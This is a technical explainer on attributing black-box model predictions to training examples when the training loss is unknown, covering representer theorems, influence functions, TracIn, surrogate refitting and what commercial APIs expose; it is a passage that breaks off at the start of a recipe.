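# Explaining black-box model predictions by training examples when the training loss is unknown

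## Training examples as explanations, and what an outsider can see

Training data attribution explains a model's prediction by pointing to the examples the model learned from. It complements input attribution, which points to parts of the input, such as words or pixels. Many training data attribution methods need the training loss, the function that scored the model's errors during training. They usually also need the model's weights and training data. Someone who can only send inputs to a commercial model and read its outputs generally has none of these.

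The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) uses as its running example a small classifier that takes a film review and outputs the probability that the review is positive. One input is the phrase "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". The correct label is negative, but the classifier predicts positive with a probability of 0.82.

This mistake can be explained by the words in the review or by the reviews in the training set. Perhaps "handsome" raised the probability more than "unfulfilling" lowered it. Or the training set may have held many warm reviews of handsome films and few in which a "but" reversed the verdict. Both explanations can be true. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) distinguish work on inputs, which explains a prediction in terms of the finished model, from work on training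 data, which explains where the model came from.

Explaining a prediction by training examples sometimes shows what to fix. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) examined an image classifier that labelled an antelope as a deer. Among the training images that counted most heavily against the right answer, they found pictures that contained an antelope and another animal but were labelled as the other animal. A map of the important pixels in the test image would not have revealed these labels.

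### Inside a small classifier

The numbers in this example are invented. The review classifier's network turns each review into a list of numbers called last-layer features. A real network has hundreds or thousands of these features, but this one has two, and their values for the "handsome but unfulfilling" review are (2, 1). A final linear layer multiplies the features by two weights, here 1 and −0.5, and adds the results to get 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5. This sum is the logit, the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability, here 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. A classifier with many classes has one logit per class.

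A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. A simple one is the inner product of their features. If a test review has features (2, 1), a training review with features (3, 0) scores 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6, and one with features (0, 2) scores 0 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 2, so the first is more similar to the test review by this measure.

For two classes, a common training loss is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If the classifier gives the positive label a probability of 0.82, the loss is about 0.2 when the label is positive and about 1.7 when it is negative. The gradient of the loss contains its rate of change with respect to each weight, and training repeatedly moves the weights in the opposite direction. For the final layer, each example's gradient is its features multiplied by the derivative of the loss with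 respect to the logit. With the log loss, that derivative is −0.18 for the positive label and 0.82 for the negative one. A review that the classifier gets wrong therefore affects the weights more than one it gets right. Another loss would give different numbers for the same outputs.

Training may end at a stationary point, where the gradient of the training objective with respect to the weights is zero. The gradients from the training examples and from any penalty on large weights then cancel out. Representer methods use this condition to write a prediction as a sum of contributions from training examples.

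### What one training example contributed

A training example's contribution is usually defined counterfactually, by how the output would have differed if the example had been absent from training. Suppose the classifier learned from just four reviews, A to D, and gives the test review a logit of 1.5. If retraining without A gives a logit of 0.9, A's score is 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. If retraining without B gives 1.9, B's score is −0.4. The signs have the same meaning in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), where removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction and removing one with a negative score should raise it.

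Retraining once per example is far too slow for most models. Koh and Liang instead estimated the effect with influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that uses first and second derivatives of the loss to calculate what a tiny change in one example's weight would do. They tested the estimates on a simple model of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects, the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. Such estimates can be poor for deep networks.

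Looking at the top-scoring examples is a weak check, because a training image may resemble the test image and still have had little effect. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more objective test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It measures how well the attribution scores predict what happens when the training set changes. To compute it, one draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training set, retrains the model on each, and adds up the scores of the examples in each subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' outputs.

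Say the scores for A, B, C and D are 0.6, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the subsets hold two reviews each:

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Logit after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| C, D | 0.4 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 |
| A, B | 0.2 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| B, D | −0.3 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |

Two subsets have swapped places, so each is one rank off, and Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6 × (1² + 1²)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Only the order counts, so the sums and the logits can be on different scales. A real evaluation averages this correlation over many test inputs and, according to Park and colleagues, takes 100 to 500 retrained models.

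Good methods get well below 1. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested TRAK, the attribution method of Park and colleagues, on a network that tells cats from dogs. They got about 0.32, even though they computed the attributions on a network with the same architecture and training data as the one being explained. Part of the difficulty is that adding up scores treats examples as if they acted independently. If the training set held two copies of review A, removing either one alone might change almost nothing, so each would score near zero, but removing both could flip the prediction.

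One can fit the scores directly to the outputs of retrained models. The resulting "datamodel" does very well on the LDS but may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares datamodels to LIME, an input attribution method that fits a linear model to outputs on altered inputs. The comparison is apt, except that an outsider can freely alter the inputs to somebody else's model but not its training set.

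The same obstacle affects the LDS, which nobody can compute for a model they can't retrain. The evidence on outsiders' methods therefore comes mostly from small models that researchers trained themselves. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the LDS tests a method against a family of models from the same training recipe, so a method could score well on the family while misdescribing the one model that a company deployed.

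### A ladder of access

The phrase "black box" doesn't reliably show what a method needs. Koh and Liang use it in their title to mean a complicated model whose predictions are hard to explain, but their method still needs "oracle access to gradients", and its user has to supply the loss. Madsen and colleagues, who sort methods by the information each one uses, reserve the phrase for methods that only evaluate the model. Their chart has an entry for input attribution under black-box access but none for influential training examples. Representer points are towards the far end of the chart, among methods that need both the dataset and the model's internals. The stricter sense fits a user of a commercial model, who has no access to gradients.

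Even the strict sense covers several situations. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, separate two. Under strict black-box access a user can only query outputs, among which they count token probabilities and loss values. Under API-based black-box access the user can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on supplied data, through the provider's interface. Zhang and colleagues start from full access and then describe five restricted scenarios: architecture known and queries allowed; architecture known but no queries; queries only; no access at all; and a known configuration with no trained model, for want of computing power. The two schemes fit onto one ladder:

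| Level of access | What the user can obtain | Zhang and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or text only | The answer, without numbers | Queries only | No separate level |
| Output probabilities | Probabilities of labels or tokens | Queries, with or without the architecture | Strict black-box |
| Fine-tuning interface | Outputs before and after further training | No separate level | API-based black-box |
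| Weights | Features, logits and gradients of any output | Part of full access | Part of white-box |
| Full training record | Weights, data, loss, training code and saved checkpoints | Full access | White-box |

The scenarios without queries fall below the lowest access level because the user cannot obtain an output to explain. A shortage of computing power is a separate problem from access. Users at any access level may also know the model's architecture, for instance from a technical report.

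A user learns more from probabilities than from a text answer. A user who sees the probabilities 0.82 and 0.18 can calculate the review classifier's logit exactly, as the logarithm of 0.82/0.18, while one who sees only "positive" learns only that the logit is above zero. If a model samples its answers at random, the user can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but after a hundred repetitions the estimate still has a standard error of about four percentage points.

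Unless an outsider has the full record, the level of access doesn't determine whether they have two other things that an attribution method may need. These are better treated as separate yes-or-no conditions.

One is knowledge of the training data, which Zhang and colleagues assume in every scenario. They argue that without the data there are no examples to score, and that researchers more often turn to membership inference, which tests whether a given example was in the training set. They also cite disclosure rules such as the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to give detailed summaries of training data. This is weak support for the assumption, because a summary doesn't list the individual examples. With fine-tuning, the assumption holds for part of the data, since the user knows every example they supplied but may know nothing about the data behind the original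 model.

Whether an outsider knows the loss is separate from whether they have the weights. A developer can publish the loss and keep the weights secret, or release the weights and leave the loss unstated. A user with the weights can compute the gradient of any output, but computing the gradient of the training loss also requires knowing the loss. With a fine-tuning interface, the user supplies the data, but the provider's code may apply a loss that the user never sees. Without the loss, the user has a list of candidate examples but can't compute the derivatives needed to weight them. Knowing the loss without the data isn't enough either, because there are no examples to apply it to.

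### What commercial interfaces return in late 2026

Language model interfaces that report probabilities give them as log probabilities ("logprobs") of tokens, the words or word fragments that a model outputs. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents an option that returns the log probability of each output token, plus those of up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. This is probably enough for a classifier that answers "positive" or "negative". But the option gives no direct way to get the probability of a text that the user supplies, such as a training review, so the loss values that Pan and colleagues include under strict black-box access are not generally available.

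The option is also missing from OpenAI's more capable GPT-6 models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop the logprobs parameters unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so they return only text. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so they can return output probabilities, but these describe an answer given without reasoning, which may differ from the answer the user wanted to explain. The documentation may also not show what works in practice. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users of the earlier GPT-5.2 got server errors when they asked for two or more alternatives per token.

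Google seems to have moved in the same direction. Dong (2025) announced logprobs for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, saying "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box". About a year later, J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Another user posted an error message showing the same problem with previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). These are users' reports, and they don't cover every Gemini model.

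Embedding endpoints do not supply the missing features. OpenAI, for example, offers one that returns a vector for any input, and a user can compute a kernel from these vectors. But the vectors come from dedicated embedding models, not from the last layer of the model whose prediction is being explained, so two reviews that are close together in one space may be far apart in the other.

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, existing self-serve customers will not be able to start new jobs. OpenAI is also retiring the models on which Pan and colleagues demonstrated attribution through this interface. Its *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned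 versions, and GPT-4o mini is due to follow on January 14, 2027. An outsider who wants to repeat that experiment will need another provider or a model with downloadable weights.

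## Why the decomposition needs the training loss

Representer methods grew out of a theorem about models simpler than neural networks. Suppose a learning algorithm picks a function that minimizes the sum of its error on the training examples and a penalty that grows with its norm, a measure of its size. By the classical representer theorem, some minimizing function is a weighted sum of kernel similarities to the training examples. Dinuzzo and Schölkopf (2012) give a short proof in *The representer theorem for Hilbert spaces*. They split any candidate function into a part built from the training examples and a part orthogonal to all of them. Dropping the orthogonal part doesn't change any training prediction, so the error stays the same, and it cannot raise the penalty.

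This argument doesn't depend on the choice of error, so it works for both squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines. Suitable weights therefore exist whatever the loss, but the theorem doesn't give their values. To find them, one has to solve the minimisation problem, which requires a specific loss.

For deep networks, finding the global minimum of the training objective is hard or impossible. Yeh and colleagues avoid this problem by working with the final layer alone and requiring only a stationary point. Their version of the theorem also gives the weights explicitly.

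### The theorem line by line

Take a network with a single logit and n training examples. Write fᵢ for the last-layer features of example i and w for the weights of the final layer, so that the example's logit is the inner product w·fᵢ. Training tries to reduce the average loss plus an L2 penalty, which is a constant λ times the squared length of w:

(1/n) Σ Lᵢ + λ‖w‖²

The proof has four steps.

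1. At a stationary point the gradient with respect to w is zero. The penalty contributes 2λw to it, so (1/n) Σ ∂Lᵢ/∂w + 2λw = 0.
2. The loss depends on w only through the logit w·fᵢ. By the chain rule, ∂Lᵢ/∂w = dᵢfᵢ, where dᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit.
3. Solving for the weights gives w = −(1/(2λn)) Σ dᵢfᵢ. This is a sum over training examples, w = Σ αᵢfᵢ, with αᵢ = −dᵢ/(2λn).
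4. Taking the inner product with the test input's features fₜ gives its logit: w·fₜ = Σ αᵢ(fᵢ·fₜ).

Here αᵢ is the importance weight of example i, and αᵢ(fᵢ·fₜ) is its representer value for this test input. With several classes, w becomes a matrix with one row per class, and each example has one importance weight per class. The proof uses only the gradient for the final layer, so the earlier layers don't have to be at a stationary point. Madsen and colleagues omit the minus sign from the importance weight, which would turn every example that raises a logit into one that lowers it.

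### Examples that raise and lower a logit

Yeh and colleagues call training examples with positive representer values excitatory, because similarity to them raises the logit, and those with negative values inhibitory. In many networks the last-layer features are never negative, so their inner products aren't either, and the sign of a representer value comes entirely from the loss derivative.

The network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer, including the one discussed above. For all 12, the same four mislabelled antelope pictures, with labels such as "zebra" or "elephant", were among the strongest inhibitors of the antelope logit.

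The log loss shows how such an image can do harm. Its derivative with respect to a class's logit is the model's probability for that class, minus one if the class is the label. If the model gives "antelope" a probability of 0.3 for an image labelled "elephant", the image's importance weight for the antelope logit is −0.3/(2λn), so the image lowers that logit for any test image with similar features. The more strongly the network responds to the antelope, the more negative the weight. Yeh and colleagues had refitted the final layer to the trained network's own outputs for these images, but the mechanism is easier to follow with labels. They suggest cleaning up such images or allowing an image to have several labels. That is a reasonable reading of the values, though only retraining would show whether it fixes the mistakes.

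The importance weights are useful even without a test image. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse images and trained a logistic regression, which got only 55% of test images right. They then simulated a user who checks images in order of importance weight, largest first, and corrects the wrong labels. This user found as many wrong labels as one guided by influence functions, and the retrained model was more accurate. A large weight means that the loss still has a large gradient on that example, which often happens when the label is wrong.

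### What goes into the formula

An outsider who wanted to compute these values would need six things.

| Ingredient | Where it enters | What breaks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Each one supplies a term | There is nothing to add up |
| Labels | Inside the loss derivative | Each example has several possible weights, one for each label it might have had |
| Loss derivative | The importance weight | The size of each contribution is unknown |
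| Last-layer features | The similarity fᵢ·fₜ | Another kernel gives other similarities, and the terms need not add up to the logit |
| Penalty | The factor 1/(2λn) | With λ unknown, every value is off by the same factor; with λ = 0, step 3 would divide by zero |
| Stationary point | The zero in step 1 | The terms add up to the wrong number |

The training loss is harder to replace with a guess than λ is, because a wrong loss can change the ranking of the examples. A wrong λ only multiplies every value by the same factor, which leaves the ranking intact.

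### One model, several losses

To isolate the effect of the loss, suppose an outsider has the data, labels, features and weights, and knows that training reached a stationary point with an L2 penalty. The model multiplies one feature by one weight. It learned from two examples, P with feature 1 and label 2, and Q with feature 2 and label 2.5. The learned weight is 1, so the model outputs 1 for P, which is 1 too low, and 2 for Q, which is 0.5 too low. The test input has feature 1, so the output to explain is 1.

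Suppose the training loss was half the squared error. Its derivative is the output minus the label, which is −1 for P and −0.5 for Q. With λ = 0.5 and n = 2, dividing the negated derivatives by 2λn = 2 gives importance weights of 0.5 and 0.25. The similarities to the test input are 1 and 2, so P and Q contribute 0.5 each. The gradient is (−1 × 1 − 0.5 × 2)/2 + 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0, which confirms that a weight of 1 is a stationary point.

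Now suppose the loss was the absolute error. Its derivative is −1 whenever the output is below the label, however large the gap. With λ = 0.75 the divisor is 3, so both importance weights are 1/3. P contributes 1/3 and Q contributes 2/3. The gradient is zero here too: (−1 × 1 − 1 × 2)/2 + 2 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.

A third loss, a quarter of the fourth power of the error, tips the balance the other way:

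| Training loss | λ | Importance weights of P and Q | Contribution of P | Contribution of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Absolute error | 0.75 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A quarter of the fourth power | 0.3125 | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The three rows share the same model, data and features, so only the unknown loss determines whether P matters as much as Q, half as much or four times as much. More queries to the model can't identify the loss, because any given input produces the same output in all three cases.

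Like representer values, removal scores depend on the loss. They measure what would change if training had left out P or Q, with the same loss and the same λ. With half the squared error, training on either example alone also gives a weight of 1, so both removal scores are zero. With the absolute error, training without P gives a weight of 1.25 and training without Q gives 0.67, so the removal scores are −0.25 and 0.33. These scores also differ from the representer values, which divide up the trained model's output and do not predict the effect of retraining.

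The penalty λ differs from row to row, but an outsider who knows the loss can calculate it, because the contributions must add up to the output. When the loss is half the squared error, the terms before division by 2λn are 1 × 1 and 0.5 × 2, which add up to 2. The output is 1, so 2λn must be 2 and λ must be 0.5. When the loss is the absolute error, the terms add up to 3, so λ must be 0.75. Any test input with a non-zero output works for this calculation. In a model with many features, several test inputs should all give the same λ. If they don't, either the assumed loss is wrong or training hadn't reached a stationary point.

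Knowing λ, however, does not determine the loss. If λ is 0.5, the loss could be half the squared error, but it could also be two thirds of the absolute error, which gives the same weight of 1. P and Q would then contribute 1/3 and 2/3.

### More unknowns than equations

Without the loss, the outsider can still try to solve for the importance weights α_P and α_Q directly. These weights have to reproduce the model's weight, which gives one equation, α_P + 2α_Q = 1, for two unknowns. All three pairs in the table satisfy it, and so do (1, 0) and (−1, 1). More test inputs add no new constraint, because every output follows from the same model weight.

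Real networks have more features, but they are usually trained on many more examples. With 512 last-layer features and 50,000 training images, each class would have 512 equations for 50,000 unknown weights. At least 49,488 of those weights could take any value, and the rest could be set to keep every prediction the same.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, state the general result using the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples. The null space of this matrix is the set of weight lists that it multiplies to zero. Adding any of these lists to the importance weights changes no prediction on any input. For P and Q, the kernel matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and its null space consists of the multiples of (2, −1). Adding 0.15 times that vector to the squared-error weights, 0.5 and 0.25, gives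 0.8 and 0.1, the weights for the fourth power. Both pairs of weights give the same predictions, and only the loss derivative determines which pair is correct.

Knowing a little about the loss narrows the range. If the loss is lowest when the output equals the label and rises on either side, both derivatives are negative here and both contributions are at least zero. If the loss is also convex and applies the same rule to every example, the derivative for P's error of 1 is at least as large in magnitude as the derivative for Q's error of 0.5. P's contribution is then between 1/3, the value for absolute error, and 1, so we still can't tell which example mattered more.

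### The same derivative in influence functions and TracIn

Other attribution methods don't rely on Theorem 3.1 of Yeh and colleagues, but Tsai and colleagues show that two of the best known also contain the loss derivative.

TracIn adds up, over checkpoints saved during training, how much a gradient step on the training example would move the test output. The size of that step depends on the gradient of the loss with respect to all the network's weights θ. By the chain rule, this gradient is the loss derivative dᵢ times the gradient of the output, so the score becomes

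−Σ (learning rate) × dᵢ × (gradient of the output for example i)·(gradient of the output for the test input),

with one term per checkpoint. The inner product at the end is a kernel, known as the neural tangent kernel, and it covers every layer instead of only the last. It is a property of the network alone. The factor in front of it is the derivative of the training loss, now taken at each checkpoint. For P and Q, a single checkpoint at the final weight gives them equal scores under half the squared error and scores in the ratio 1 to 2 under the absolute error, the same split as before.

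Influence functions also factor into −dᵢ times a kernel, but their kernel places the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, between the two output gradients. Both dᵢ and the kernel therefore depend on the loss. For P and Q, the average second derivative is 2.5 under half the squared error. It is zero under the absolute error, so the inverse doesn't exist unless the Hessian includes the penalty.

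Tsai and colleagues also prove that any method meeting five conditions must have this form of an importance weight times a kernel. One condition is that scores change continuously with the test input. Another is that a training example with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other. The proof doesn't specify the importance weights, so a method without a loss derivative could still meet the conditions, but it would need another way to choose the weights, and that choice matters in practice.

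In one experiment, Tsai and colleagues trained small image classifiers and kept the neural tangent kernel fixed while changing only the importance weights. They removed the training examples with the most negative scores and measured how much the prediction score rose, averaged over several removal sizes. On handwritten digits, the rise was 2.41 with loss derivatives from the finished model and 3.52 with derivatives summed over training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was 2.81 and 3.26. They write that this is probably because the loss flattens out by the end of training and its gradients carry less information. If that is right, an outsider would want to know the loss at every step and the model's outputs at that step.

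### Several stages, several losses

The theorem assumes that one objective produced the final weights, but developers train large language models in stages. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists pre-training and instruction tuning among the stages for the most powerful current models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across large amounts of text, and normally every token counts towards the loss. Instruction tuning uses prompts paired with answers. In the version that *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) analyses, the loss is the average log loss over the answer's tokens alone. The same question-and-answer pair would thus have different derivatives in the two stages, because the question's tokens would count towards the loss in pre-training but serve only as context in instruction tuning.

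A second training stage can badly distort the decomposition even when its loss is known. Suppose the model that was trained on P and Q with half the squared error is then fine-tuned for one step, without a penalty, on a new example R with feature 1 and label 3. The model outputs 1 for R, so the derivative of the loss is −2, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight from 1 to 1.2. If the stages are kept separate, P and Q each contribute 0.5 to the new test output and R contributes 0.2. Suppose the theorem is instead applied to all three examples at once, as if the final weight were a stationary point, with λ set so that the contributions sum to 1.2. P then contributes 0.34, Q 0.09 and R 0.77, with R's share the largest because the model still fits it worst.

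The final weights equal the starting weights plus all the updates, so in principle one can attribute them to individual training steps without relying on a stationary point. That requires the loss, the data and the state of the model at each step. Even within pre-training, the final state is a poor guide to the earlier ones. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) followed 18 variants of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, through 154 checkpoints each. It found that the kinds of data that moved a model most towards its final weights shifted consistently during training.

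### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning there may be no label. The model generates an answer, a scoring procedure assigns it a reward, and the update makes that answer more or less likely. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, studied a widely used algorithm for this, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Its central term multiplies the advantage, an estimate of how much better the answer was than the model's average, by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. This term pushes the answer's probability up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative, but its derivative is zero once the ratio has left a narrow range in that direction. The text of an answer doesn't show which of these cases applied.

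To recompute the derivative, an outsider would need the advantages that training actually used, including their errors, which can matter a great deal. In a small navigation game, Hu and colleagues compared the estimated advantages with averages over many simulated runs. The records that did the most harm to learning had large errors, and their estimates often had the wrong sign. A developer who disclosed only that it used PPO would therefore leave most of the derivative unknown.

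The training data are also a problem, because the model generates them. Hu and colleagues point out that existing attribution methods assume a fixed dataset, whereas here each record changes the model and therefore the records it generates later. They avoid this problem by explaining one round of training at a time, since the data are fixed within a round.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate an example's influence across rounds, both through later weight updates and through the data that the model later collects. On two simulated robots, their estimator reached an LDS of 0.19 and 0.22, against 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Leaving out the effect on later data made almost no difference, which is encouraging for anyone who cannot model that effect. But the test covered just two consecutive rounds, and scores of about 0.2 are low for a method with access to every gradient and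 every record.

Results for a language model are no better. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to plant a behaviour with a known cause in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then tried to trace the behaviour to the sampled answers that had taught it. Ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, without reference to the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. On two of three training runs, this ranking equalled or beat the best method that took the behaviour into account. These methods need the loss, but attribution was unreliable here even with the loss, the gradients and the sampled answers all available.

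### Weight decay that isn't an L2 penalty

Theorem 3.1 depends on the term 2λw, which comes from an L2 penalty. Large models are often trained with weight decay instead, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The two are equivalent under plain gradient descent, as *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows by writing out a single step. They differ in AdamW, an optimiser widely used for large models. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's typical size, but its weight decay is "decoupled", meaning it is applied without this division.

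The difference changes the condition in step 1. In *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW* (Wang and Ning, 2026), the gradient of the loss at an equilibrium cancels λDw instead of λw, where D multiplies each weight by a number that depends on its average squared gradient. Solving for the final layer's weights still gives a sum over training examples, but computing the similarity between two inputs now requires dividing each feature's product by the corresponding entry of D.

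Dividing by the entries of D can change the order of the examples. In the film review example, the training reviews with features (3, 0) and (0, 2) had similarities of 6 and 2 to the test review. If the entries of D were 2 and 0.5, these would become 6/2 = 3 and 2/0.5 = 4, reversing their order. An outsider who had the features would still need D, which depends on the loss gradients of the whole training set.

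Chen and colleagues give a different account of AdamW, which assumes exact gradients rather than estimates from random samples. Their analysis suggests that AdamW minimises the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, although they note that nobody has proved it converges. If the solution lies strictly inside these limits, the gradient of the loss alone is zero, so there is no penalty term from which to solve for w, just as when λ = 0.

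If the solution lies on a limit placed on the weights, the decomposition may not exist. Dinuzzo and Schölkopf prove that, for broad families of training problems, the classical theorem holds only if the penalty depends on the ordinary length of the weight vector and never falls as that length grows. A separate limit on each weight does not meet this condition. Suppose a model has a single training example with features (2, 1) and label 3, and both weights must lie between −1 and 1. Only the weights (1, 1) fit the label, but the theorem would require them to be a multiple of (2, 1), which they are not.

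AdamW may also never converge. Wang and Ning prove that, with small weight decay, an idealised version of it converges to a single point if the loss has isolated critical points with at most one flat direction each. For two flat directions, they construct a loss with a unique minimum around which the weights keep moving indefinitely. They do not claim that any commercial model behaves this way, but their mathematical example shows that long training with AdamW does not guarantee reaching a stationary point.

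### Stopping early

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers seldom train neural networks to convergence in practice. Suppose that training the small model on P and Q with half the squared error and λ = 0.5 stops at a weight of 0.9, 10% short of the value at convergence, which is 1. The test output is then 0.9. The formula gives P an importance weight of 0.55 and Q one of 0.35, so they contribute 0.55 and 0.70. These contributions add up to 1.25, which is 39% higher than the test output.

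The error in the sum comes from the leftover gradient divided by 2λ, so it grows as the penalty shrinks. In one experiment, Yeh and colleagues used λ = 0.001, which would multiply any leftover gradient by 500. They warn that the method needs a stationary point "with high precision" and recommend finishing the final layer with a more exact optimiser. *PARIS* (2025), which uses representer values to prune training sets, similarly warns that the weights a network learns by back-propagation may not equal the optimum in the formula. A developer can continue training the final layer until the gradient vanishes, but an outsider can't do this to somebody else's model and may be unable to measure the leftover gradient.

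Influence functions rely on a similar assumption, since their derivation starts from a true minimum of the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues tested them on GPT-2-type language models that they had trained with and without the sentences that taught a given fact or grammatical pattern. On average, the examples that the methods ranked as influential were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern.

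## Choosing a loss and decomposing a substitute

An outsider can avoid these obstacles by decomposing a surrogate, a simpler model that reproduces the target model's outputs. They choose its loss and penalty and train it in a single stage until the gradient vanishes. Every condition of the representer theorem then holds for the surrogate by construction, even if the developer trained the target model with three losses, AdamW and early stopping.

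The argument for this approach is that a prediction depends only on the function from inputs to outputs. If two models give the same output for every input, and one has a known loss and an exact decomposition, its contributions also add up to the other's predictions. On this view, the training loss was only a way to reach the function, which anyone can study by querying the model.

### Refitting the last layer

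Yeh and colleagues used this idea for networks that somebody had already trained, perhaps without an L2 penalty. Adding the penalty and retraining on the labels could lead to a different stationary point and a network that behaves differently. They therefore keep the earlier layers fixed, refit the final layer, and replace each label with the given network's own output. The objective becomes

(1/n) Σ L(given output for example i, refitted output for example i) + λ‖w‖²

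Yeh and colleagues call a loss "suitable" if it is convex and any weights that minimise it reproduce the given network's final outputs. A classifier's final outputs come from the softmax, which turns several logits into probabilities that add up to one. Cross-entropy, which extends the log loss from labels to probabilities, is suitable for the softmax. The proof again uses the chain rule, which shows that an example's loss derivative times its features is zero at a minimum. The derivative must therefore be zero unless the features are all zero. For cross-entropy, the derivative is the refitted probability minus the given one, so the two probabilities are equal. Yeh and colleagues also found a suitable loss for the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, so the method can explain hidden units as well.

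With the penalty switched on, the refitted probabilities no longer match the network's exactly. For each class, an example's importance weight is the network's probability minus the refitted one, divided by 2λn. Suppose the network gives "antelope" a probability of 0.3 for an image labelled "elephant", and the refitted layer gives 0.299. The importance weight for the antelope logit is then 0.001/(2λn), which is positive. The formula that used the label gave −0.3/(2λn). A label affects the refit only through the network's outputs. The mislabelled antelope pictures still came out as inhibitors, presumably because the network had learned to give "antelope" too low a probability on them.

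Yeh and colleagues checked the refit on VGG-16, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10 and λ = 0.001. The procedure took less than a minute. They then computed the softmax outputs from the representer values, and the correlation with the actual outputs was almost 1 for both training and test images.

The method is also fast. On CIFAR-10, refitting took about 7 seconds, and scoring every training image for one test image took another 0.1 seconds. Influence functions took 267 seconds per test image. For 50 test images, the totals are about 12 seconds and 3.7 hours. On more than 300 of 1,000 test images, influence functions also gave every training image a score of exactly zero. They measure changes in the loss, which can be flat, whereas representer values add up to the logit.

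### From the last layer to any kernel

The refit still needs last-layer features, which an outsider doesn't have. Tsai and colleagues removed this requirement with what they call generalized representers, which multiply an importance weight by any valid kernel. Besides continuity and the rule about examples with no effect on themselves, their theorem mentioned above sets three conditions:

- If example A has no effect on B, then B has no effect on A, provided that each affects itself.
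- Effects multiply to the same number in both directions around a loop. For three examples, the effect of A on B times B on C times C on A equals the effect of A on C times C on B times B on A.
- For any group of examples, the table of their effects on one another has a determinant of at least zero. This holds, for instance, if each example raises its own output by more than the combined size of its effects on the others.

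The loop condition lets A affect B more than B affects A, but only to the extent that A has a larger weight overall. The determinant condition is mainly technical and helps guarantee a valid kernel.

A further condition, efficiency, requires the scores to add up to the model's output. No choice of weights can achieve this if the target model isn't a weighted sum of the chosen kernel's similarities. Tsai and colleagues then settle for the closest such sum, which they find by "projecting" the target model onto the functions that the kernel can build from the examples. Write f for the target model and g for the surrogate. They minimise the average loss between g(xᵢ) and f(xᵢ) plus a penalty on the norm of g. With the penalty scaled as in Theorem 3.1, the solution has the weights

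αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) × the derivative of L(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)) with respect to g(xᵢ).

Tsai and colleagues call this the surrogate derivative. It has the same form as the importance weight in Theorem 3.1, except that L is now the user's loss and the target model's output replaces the label. If the kernel is the inner product of last-layer features, the result is Yeh and colleagues' refit. But the user can choose any valid kernel, and the examples need not come from the training set.

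Tsai and colleagues suggest using the target model's training loss as L, so that the surrogate also imitates how the target depends on its training examples. Someone who doesn't know that loss can't follow this suggestion, but the formula works with any differentiable convex loss.

### The recipe with output-only access

For the film review classifier, an outsider would proceed as follows.

1. Collect candidate examples, say 2,000 reviews that the developer probably used for training.
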